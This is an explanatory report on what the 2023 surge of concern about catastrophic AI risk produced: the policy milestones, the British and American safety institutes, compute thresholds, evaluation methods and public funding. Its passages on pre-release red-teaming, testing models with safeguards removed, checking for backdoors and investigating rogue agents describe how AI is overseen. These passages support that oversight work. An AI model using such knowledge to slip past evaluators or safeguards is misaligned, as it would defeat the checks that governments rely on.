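# What the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk produced and what it did not

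## The 2023 surge and how to judge what lasted

The 2023 surge was a rise in public, press and government attention to catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or very large economic damage. It lasted from about March to November. Before then, governments had treated AI mostly as a matter of discrimination, privacy and jobs, and talk of human extinction was confined to a fairly small circle of researchers and philosophers. By early November, 28 countries and the European Union had issued a joint declaration that used the word "catastrophic". Around those months, governments also founded institutes, companies published promises, and campaigners pressed for licences, a pause and an international agency.

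### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025). OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* on 29 March that the letter had more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but the pause did not happen.

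On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, said that he had left Google. DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect Google, and that he said the company had acted responsibly. Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer thought so.

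On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

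Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They agreed that extinction risk had gone mainstream that year but disputed that it was an urgent priority. They argued that people misusing AI would do serious harm well before any rogue system could, and that the executives who had signed were proposing regulation that would entrench their own companies.

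Most official action came in the second half of the year. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their promises, which included internal and external security testing of their systems before release. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government.

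Two days later the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), countries including China, India and the United States acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the closing day, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, backed testing new models before and after release, and the British government launched its AI Safety Institute. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. Perrigo (2023) noted in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that officials had not tried to agree on enforceable rules.

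### Frontier models, compute thresholds and evaluations

The governments at Bletchley focused on "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas older systems usually did one job. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and well behind it three years later. This makes laws harder to draft, because a company needs to know before it starts a project whether the law will apply. Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels therefore chose a criterion based on something they could count.

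They chose to count training compute. A model consists of a very large set of numerical values, its parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes, regardless of how fast the computer runs. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A compute threshold is a total that triggers legal requirements. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

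Researchers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb, which was still in use in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to produce the model's prediction, then about four more to calculate how the parameters should change, for a total of six. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That is about a thirtieth of the European threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Llama 3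 Herd of Models* (2024). That is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one, so the same model could be subject to the European duties and not the American ones.

Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, an outsider such as the data centre's owner can check it, and only companies with a great deal of money reach the thresholds. They also call compute a crude proxy for danger. A small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. They estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about twenty months. A fixed threshold that covers a handful of models when a law passes will therefore cover many more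 a few years later unless somebody revises it.

A compute threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look, often through a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Evaluators might ask a model to find and exploit a software flaw or to help with a step in making a pathogen, and try to persuade it to bypass its developer's safeguards. The countries that backed testing at Bletchley wanted particular attention to national security and public safety, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

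How much evaluators learn depends a good deal on their access to the model. Through a programming interface, they see little beyond its answers. With the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, they can remove safeguards or train it further to find out what others might get it to do. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did not say at Bletchley which kind of access governments would have, as Perrigo pointed out, or how the new promise differed from the "early or priority access" he had announced from three companies in June.

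### Two models of how attention becomes policy

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a theory of moments like the 2023 surge, which he called policy windows. He based it on 247 interviews, mostly with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the United States in the late 1970s. He described problems, proposals and politics as separate streams. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis or a striking report. Specialists, meanwhile, work on proposals for years without a particular crisis in mind and drop the ones that look unworkable. Elections and shifts in public mood happen on their own schedule. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes officials receptive, and an advocate who already has a proposal can then present it as the solution. The window closes soon afterwards, because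 officials feel that they have dealt with the matter, the people in office change, or nobody has a workable proposal. For 2023, the model implies that ideas specialists had drafted in advance would do better than ideas improvised that spring, largely regardless of merit. Kingdon studied only the US federal government, so the model fits London or Brussels less closely.

"Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about the problem while most people take no notice. Then some event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem if it tries. People go on to discover what a solution would cost and who benefits from the status quo. Interest declines as some lose heart and others get bored, until a newer issue replaces the old one,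 which settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle most likely where most people do not suffer from the problem day to day, a description that fits catastrophic AI risk in 2023 fairly well. But he also observed that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm tend to outlive it and continue to have some effect.

Neither Downs nor Kingdon offered a way to predict when the turning points would come. Observers can be sure that a window has closed only some time afterward, and a return of interest in 2026 fits one of Downs's revivals as easily as a second of Kingdon's windows. The two models are therefore weak as forecasts and more useful as a guide to what to examine, namely which proposals were ready before March 2023 and which bodies had a budget by the time the public had moved on.

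### Durability, attribution and adequacy

Durability is the simplest of the three tests for judging a result of the surge. A durable result has a basis in law or a budget, has survived a change of government, and is still in use. A result can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a statute can stay in force while nobody applies it, and officials can keep up a practice for years based on an exchange of letters. The White House commitments of July 2023 had no statute or budget behind them, which made them easy to obtain but dependent on the goodwill of the companies' future leaders.

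Judging whether the surge caused a result means asking what would have happened without it, and any answer is partly guesswork. Dates give a first check, though they are better at excluding causes than at establishing them. The White House said in July 2023 that it was already drafting an executive order, so the Bletchley summit cannot have been the origin of the order that Biden signed two days before the summit opened.

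A result is adequate if it does what its proposers wanted, but different proposers wanted different things. The British government set its new institute the modest first milestone of having an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models. The pause letter called for much more, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. An institute could fully meet the government's aim without achieving most of what the letter called for. Anyone judging adequacy therefore has to say whose aim they are using. Judging a result adequate also doesn't settle whether the aim was a good one, which Lazar and his colleagues would deny in several cases.

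The US government's early look at new models is a small result, and whether it lasted depends on the test applied. The legal duty ended with the change of government, but the practice continued in voluntary form. Biden's order obliged developers above the threshold to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed order 14409, under which the government asks developers for a 30-day window to examine new models before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. Certain tasks in the two orders are similar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between the two orders, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for NIST, the federal standards institute, to see major models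 before and after release.

It is much less clear whether the surge deserves credit for the 2026 order. The surge may have supplied a template, because companies had been promising something like the order's early access since the July commitments. It is harder to argue that the surge supplied the motive. Under the order, agencies are to select models by their cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift of focus from safety, in the sense of building human values into AI systems, to security against outside threats. An administration worried about AI-assisted hacking might well have asked for early access even if nobody had written an open letter in 2023.

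The result does worst on adequacy. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that agencies may define the covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. A month of voluntary review could still be useful to officials who want to know what a model can do to a power grid before the model spreads. The pause letter called for outside experts to oversee safety rules strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The arrangement falls far short of that, because the order lets developers release models without anyone's permission.

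## Government AI safety institutes

The 2023 surge produced a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Three years later both were still operating, but under new names. Neither could order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release.

### The British institute

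The British government announced a taskforce on frontier models on 24 April 2023, about a month after the pause letter and a week before Hinton's departure from Google became public. It appointed the taskforce's leadership on 18 June. The taskforce published its first progress report 81 days later, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG. By then it had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, and Bengio had joined its advisory board. The AI Safety Institute that Sunak's government launched at Bletchley in November was therefore largely the taskforce's existing team, renamed and intended to last longer.

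The institute tested 16 models in its first year. In *Our First Year*, a November 2024 post, director Oliver Ilott and chief technology officer Jade Leung listed the areas the tests covered: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, AI agents that act on their own, the strength of developers' safeguards, and effects on society. The institute also ran the secretariat for Bengio's international scientific report on AI safety, funded outside researchers, and released its testing software, Inspect, for free. Other governments and some leading developers were already using Inspect.

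On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, that would work on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also describes a new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

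Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The record mostly supports them. Neither bias nor free speech appeared among the test areas that Ilott and Leung had listed three months earlier, although the vague heading "effects on society" could have covered some of it. Research under that heading continued, and the AI Security Institute later published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, read the military partnership as a turn towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. That partnership was new, so the renaming changed whom the institute worked with, though it had little effect on the tests.

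The announcement mentioned no cuts to staff. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Its leadership has been less stable. The interim director that summer was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September. By the end of November, the date of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

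The institute's legal position is weaker than its size might suggest. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers can move it, rename it or close it without a vote in Parliament. It is also unclear which department it now belongs to. Its website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but a House of Commons committee letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade. In 2024 Ilott and Leung reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it would need. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

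### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute started more slowly. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, but did not name its leaders until February 2024. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control. According to CFG, the institute's early work included evaluations of AI models before and after release, research on detecting deepfakes, technical standards, and convening other countries' institutes.

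The US AI Safety Institute survived Trump's return to office, although he rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is hostile in tone to what went before, and Lutnick complains in it that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. The tasks it lists are much less of a break with the past. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

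CAISI's remit now included examining the AI systems of America's adversaries for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, following international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It no longer included deepfake detection. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. He was right about the testing, but the institute's wider purpose had shifted. Slides presented by CAISI's chief of staff in March 2026 (NIST, 2026) listed the adoption of AI throughout the American economy as the first focus area. The others were foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection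 from adversaries.

The institute got its third name in the autumn of 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change presumably came from an order Trump signed in late September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISSI's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

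A run of departures in 2026 affected the American body more than either renaming did. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), leaving the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, in charge of both organisations. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that in November the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing. It describes the centre as "tiny" and puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

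Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report in *The Information* of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and the centre has little protection, since a cabinet secretary was able to remake it in 2025 with just an announcement.

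### How an institute tests a model

An institute needs an access agreement to test a model before release, because nobody outside the company can otherwise use it. The American institute, now called CAISI, announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports.

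Under these agreements, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This should help when testers need classified knowledge, for instance about weapons, to judge an answer.

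The evaluators then run a suite of tests. Ilott and Leung describe three methods, which differ a good deal in cost and in what they can establish. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick reading of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model and look for dangerous help that a fixed list of questions would miss. Human uplift studies come closest to the question that governments care about, which is whether access to the model makes a person more dangerous. They resemble randomised trials. Researchers give some participants the model, have others work without it, and compare how well the two groups do at a task that could contribute to harm. Participants might be complete novices or computer science undergraduates, depending on whom the evaluators are worried about. In its simplest form, the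 measure is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a task with the model and 20 out of 100 complete it without. The uplift is ten percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about six points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than twenty points. An institute therefore needs many participants to detect a modest effect, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the institute has recruited them. Benchmarks are much faster, but they don't show whether a model with a high score would help a real attacker.

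The British evaluators also test models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks by building simulated computer networks and letting a model try to break into them. One exercise in 2026 was a 32-step attack. Attacks with many steps are harder because a single failure can end the attempt. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each step right and could not retry, it would complete all 32 about 3 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would do so about 72 per cent of the time. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so this arithmetic overstates the difficulty. But it suggests why a fairly small gain in reliability could turn a model that nearly always fails at a long attack into one that usually succeeds, and why tests of single skills may give governments little warning of the change.

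After the tests, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). NIST likewise describes its agreements as a way of driving "voluntary product improvements", and the institutes cannot require developers to fix a problem before releasing a model.

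Publication is the last step, and it is only partial. The British institute never certifies a model as safe, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. There are good reasons for both policies. For example, a full account of how evaluators got round a safeguard would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But outsiders therefore see only some of the results and have to take the rest on trust.

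### What open-weight models change

A 2026 result from Britain's AI Security Institute bears directly on how much any of this testing can achieve. The institute compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were released four to seven months after closed models that performed about as well. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

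GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. By the institute's estimate, it let anyone download cyber abilities that only closed services had offered when they first appeared, between about November 2025 and February 2026. If a test before release persuades a company to add strong safeguards to a closed model, similar abilities may still be available without those safeguards roughly half a year later. Half a year is enough time to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, if somebody uses it for that. But the institute's influence over a closed model's developer does not extend to the open model that follows, and the interval appears to be shrinking.

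CAISI tested the same two models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later published an assessment of GLM-5.2. Two governments that test the same systems can catch each other's mistakes only if both share their findings, which is useful while the field's methods are still unsettled.

### The international network

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, and ran several joint exercises over the following months. A wider network grew out of the second AI summit, held in Seoul that May. CFG lists eleven parties to the network agreement: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In November 2024, shortly before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Ilott and Leung counted ten institutes or equivalent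 bodies in it.

The word "equivalent" covers a lot of variety. Canada had set aside five years of funding but had published few details of its plans when CFG made its comparison. The European Union and Singapore adapted existing organisations, whereas Japan was building a new institute from the ground up. Their main work differed too, as did that of the French centre:

| Body | Parent organisation | Main work in 2024 |
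|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A directorate-general of the European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act, drafting codes of practice, evaluating general-purpose models for systemic risk |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Working out how to design and carry out evaluations, research on possible standards |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with the AI Verify Foundation | Testing, safer model design, tracing AI-generated content |
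| France AI Evaluation Centre | Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, a measurement laboratory | New evaluations and a recurring evaluation campaign |

Singapore's centre dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT, so the surge can at most have given it a new role. It had already red-teamed a frontier model by the time of CFG's comparison. The EU AI Office was the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers, which come from the AI Act. CFG doubted that it could both regulate and do the work of a safety institute well. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the American institute had filled its equivalent post within 74 days of naming its leadership. CFG also thought that companies might be less open with a body that could later enforce the law against them.

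The network can help its members agree on how to measure a danger, so that a worrying result in one country is meaningful in another, but it cannot bind them. Shared software makes this agreement easier, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. Agreeing on how to respond to a worrying result is likely to be harder, particularly since the US government has told its institute to resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

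### Voluntary access and its limits

The main criticism of the institutes is that companies give them access as a favour and can ignore what they find. This criticism gained force in September 2026, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute regained its access after 17 days, but conclude that it can no longer take such access for granted. The episode showed that the British arrangement depended on the goodwill of the American government as well as that of a few companies.

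Critics in Parliament have questioned the institute's results. In a Commons debate on 20 May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister answered that some of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. The example gives only limited support to the case for a power to block releases, because a veto would have stopped Grok only if the institute had tested for that harm and treated it as grounds for refusal, and its main tests deal with other dangers.

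Defenders of the institutes can reply that governments needed people who understood the models before they could write sensible rules, and that by 2026 they had such people. Ilott and Leung wanted to give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", and never promised a veto. By that standard the British institute has done well. It had three years of practice when the cyber abilities of AI models became an urgent matter for ministers, and one of its founders was advising the prime minister. The British government announced more money for the institute in October 2026, as governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government could expand an existing team, whereas in April 2023 it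 had been starting almost from nothing.

The reply works less well for the United States, because expertise inside a government helps only if the people in charge want to hear it. CAISI also had expertise to offer. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it has a role in the testing that the administration now asks of developers before release. But it had no permanent director in the second half of that year, when officials most needed its advice, and its public reports had stopped.

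There is also a case for voluntary access. Some companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, which suggests that having to earn access kept its standards up. A legal right to test models might produce grudging, minimal cooperation. It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument, because the companies' remarks were anecdotal and they had an interest in keeping the arrangement voluntary.

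Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have the institute rely less on early access to models. They propose that it help private British testing firms grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. This would make the institute more useful and less exposed to another quarrel with Washington. But somebody still has to examine the most capable models before their public release, and the institute can't do that if a developer withholds a new model. To guarantee access, Parliament would have to pass the law that ministers were planning in 2024 and include a right of access, which the original plan may or may not have included. Even then, most of the companies are American, and the law could leave them caught between a legal duty in Britain and a request from the White House.

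## Public money for AI safety compared with AI investment

Government work on AI safety has had fairly small budgets. In 2025 the British, American and Canadian institutes and the EU AI Office together had about $154 million, on a generous count. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly 2,700 times as much on buildings and equipment that year. The gap widened in 2026, until both the British and the American governments proposed larger sums.

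### What governments have committed

In April 2023, the British government announced the first large sum, £100 million for its taskforce. CFG counts it as funding for the AI Safety Institute, but the government's plans at the time were broader. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest the money in AI infrastructure and public service procurement, and pilots in public services would start within six months. Safety was one aim alongside economic growth and national capability, and the announcement did not divide the money among them.

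In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the Labour government gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, broke this down into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million planned for 2025/26. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations, but that may be optimistic because the budget doesn't rise with prices. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £60 million in the final year would buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first. Over the same four years, DSIT planned to spend £558 million, more than twice as much, on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

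The chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million for the institute in his 2026 Budget, equal to half its four-year settlement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years the money covers. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the Budget's total for AI security at more than £415 million. Most of that pays for defences against attackers and disease, including £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for software vulnerabilities. A further £40 million, reported in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), is closer to the worries of 2023 because it will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

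Britain's research grants are much smaller. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million and awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can support 25 projects at the maximum grant. ARIA, a government agency for high-risk research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. DSIT's plans give ARIA £184 million for 2025/26 but do not separate that programme from the agency's other work.

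The American institute has had less money and has had to secure it every year. Its first appropriation was up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First Of Its Kind Funding* called a "down payment". But FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute, by then called CAISI, received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research that year, including CAISI's funding.

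For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's current budget as $11 million, slightly above FedScoop's figure. The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

CFG's comparison gives funding figures for other members of the international network. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million that the European Commission had moved from existing budgets. Singapore's centre received its set-up grant of 50 million Singapore dollars in 2022, before the surge.

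| Recipient | Period | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | From April 2023 | £100m | Announced, partly for other purposes | UK government |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66m | Planned | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Planned | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 Budget | £120m extra | Announced | HM Treasury |
| UK Challenge Fund | Whole programme | £5m | Announced | Government Technology |
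| American institute | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m a year | Appropriated | FedScoop |
| American institute | Fiscal 2027 | $28m | Requested | Gates and Szakal |
| Canada's institute | 2024 to 2029 | C$50m | Budgeted | CFG |
| EU AI Office | Set-up | €46.5m | Moved from existing budgets | CFG |

These figures are commitments, and actual spending may differ. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what it spends each year, because it can move money between years or away from programmes that underperform. In the United States, Congress set CAISI's funding at "up to" $10 million, so CAISI may receive less. The British government's £240 million appeared in both the Spending Review and DSIT's plans, so it could be counted twice.

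The public funding has nonetheless lasted better than much else from 2023. Sunak's successors committed funding for the British institute to 2030, and Congress kept funding its American counterpart, CAISI, after Trump returned to office. The British funding is more secure because it covers four years, whereas CAISI depends on an annual spending bill.

### The ratio to private investment

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had about $410 billion in combined capital spending in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, a 2026 Tom's Hardware article.

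The calculation of public funding below uses round exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar. It counts the EU AI Office's whole set-up budget as one year's funding, which errs on the high side, and divides Canada's five-year sum evenly. It leaves out the Challenge Fund to avoid double counting, in case the institute pays for it from its own budget.

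- UK AI Security Institute: £66 million ≈ $86 million
- American institute: $10 million
- Canada's institute: C$10 million ≈ $7 million
- EU AI Office: €46.5 million ≈ $51 million
- Total: about $154 million

$410 billion ÷ $154 million ≈ 2,700

For every $100 that the four companies invested, these governments set aside about four cents. In 2026 the British figure fell to £60 million, which brings the public total to about $146 million if the others stayed the same. The planned $725 billion in private investment is almost 5,000 times that. If the British institute managed to spend all of Healey's extra £120 million within the year, the ratio would be about 2,400, only a little better than in 2025. A year's growth in private investment was enough to offset nearly all the effect of the largest increase that any of these bodies had received.

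A broader definition of safety money changes the result a good deal. Each of the lower rows in this table adds one item to the 2025 total:

| What counts as public safety money | Total | Private investment per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| The four bodies above | $154m | $2,700 |
| With the rest of NIST's AI research | $199m | $2,100 |
| With the whole of ARIA's budget | $393m | $1,000 |
| With £900m of British public computing | $1.3bn | $310 |

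The last two rows are upper limits on safety spending. Most of ARIA's money is not for AI safety. The British government announced the £900 million in 2023 for a new supercomputer and a shared computing resource for AI research, mainly to support innovation, and construction would take more than a year. Safety researchers could use some of that computing power, but so could people building more capable models. The US National Science Foundation also funds AI safety research, but it is harder to include because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion for the whole foundation and does not give a figure for safety.

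Philanthropic grants could matter more than their size suggests, because the public total is so low. Donors would have to give about $256 million a year to bring the 2025 ratio down to 1,000 to one, which a few very rich people could afford. Bringing it down to 100 to one would take nearly $4 billion.

Companies' spending on safety could easily exceed governments'. Companies do not normally report this spending separately, and people disagree about what counts as safety work, since making a chatbot more reliable may also make it more profitable. But if the four companies spent the equivalent of just 0.1 per cent of their capital budgets on safety, that would be $410 million, more than two and a half times the public total. Most people studying the dangers of AI would then work for its developers, which is a reason to want public institutes even if they do only a small share of the research.

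### What the money buys

The ratio of public safety funding to AI investment is a poor guide to how much testing governments need. Capital spending buys land, buildings and chips, and for these companies it also includes assets that have little to do with AI. A testing institute mainly needs skilled people and access to models. In its anniversary post, the British AI Safety Institute said that building its tests took thousands of hours of staff time. The amount of testing work depends more on the number of new models and the range of dangers each might pose than on how many data centres a company has.

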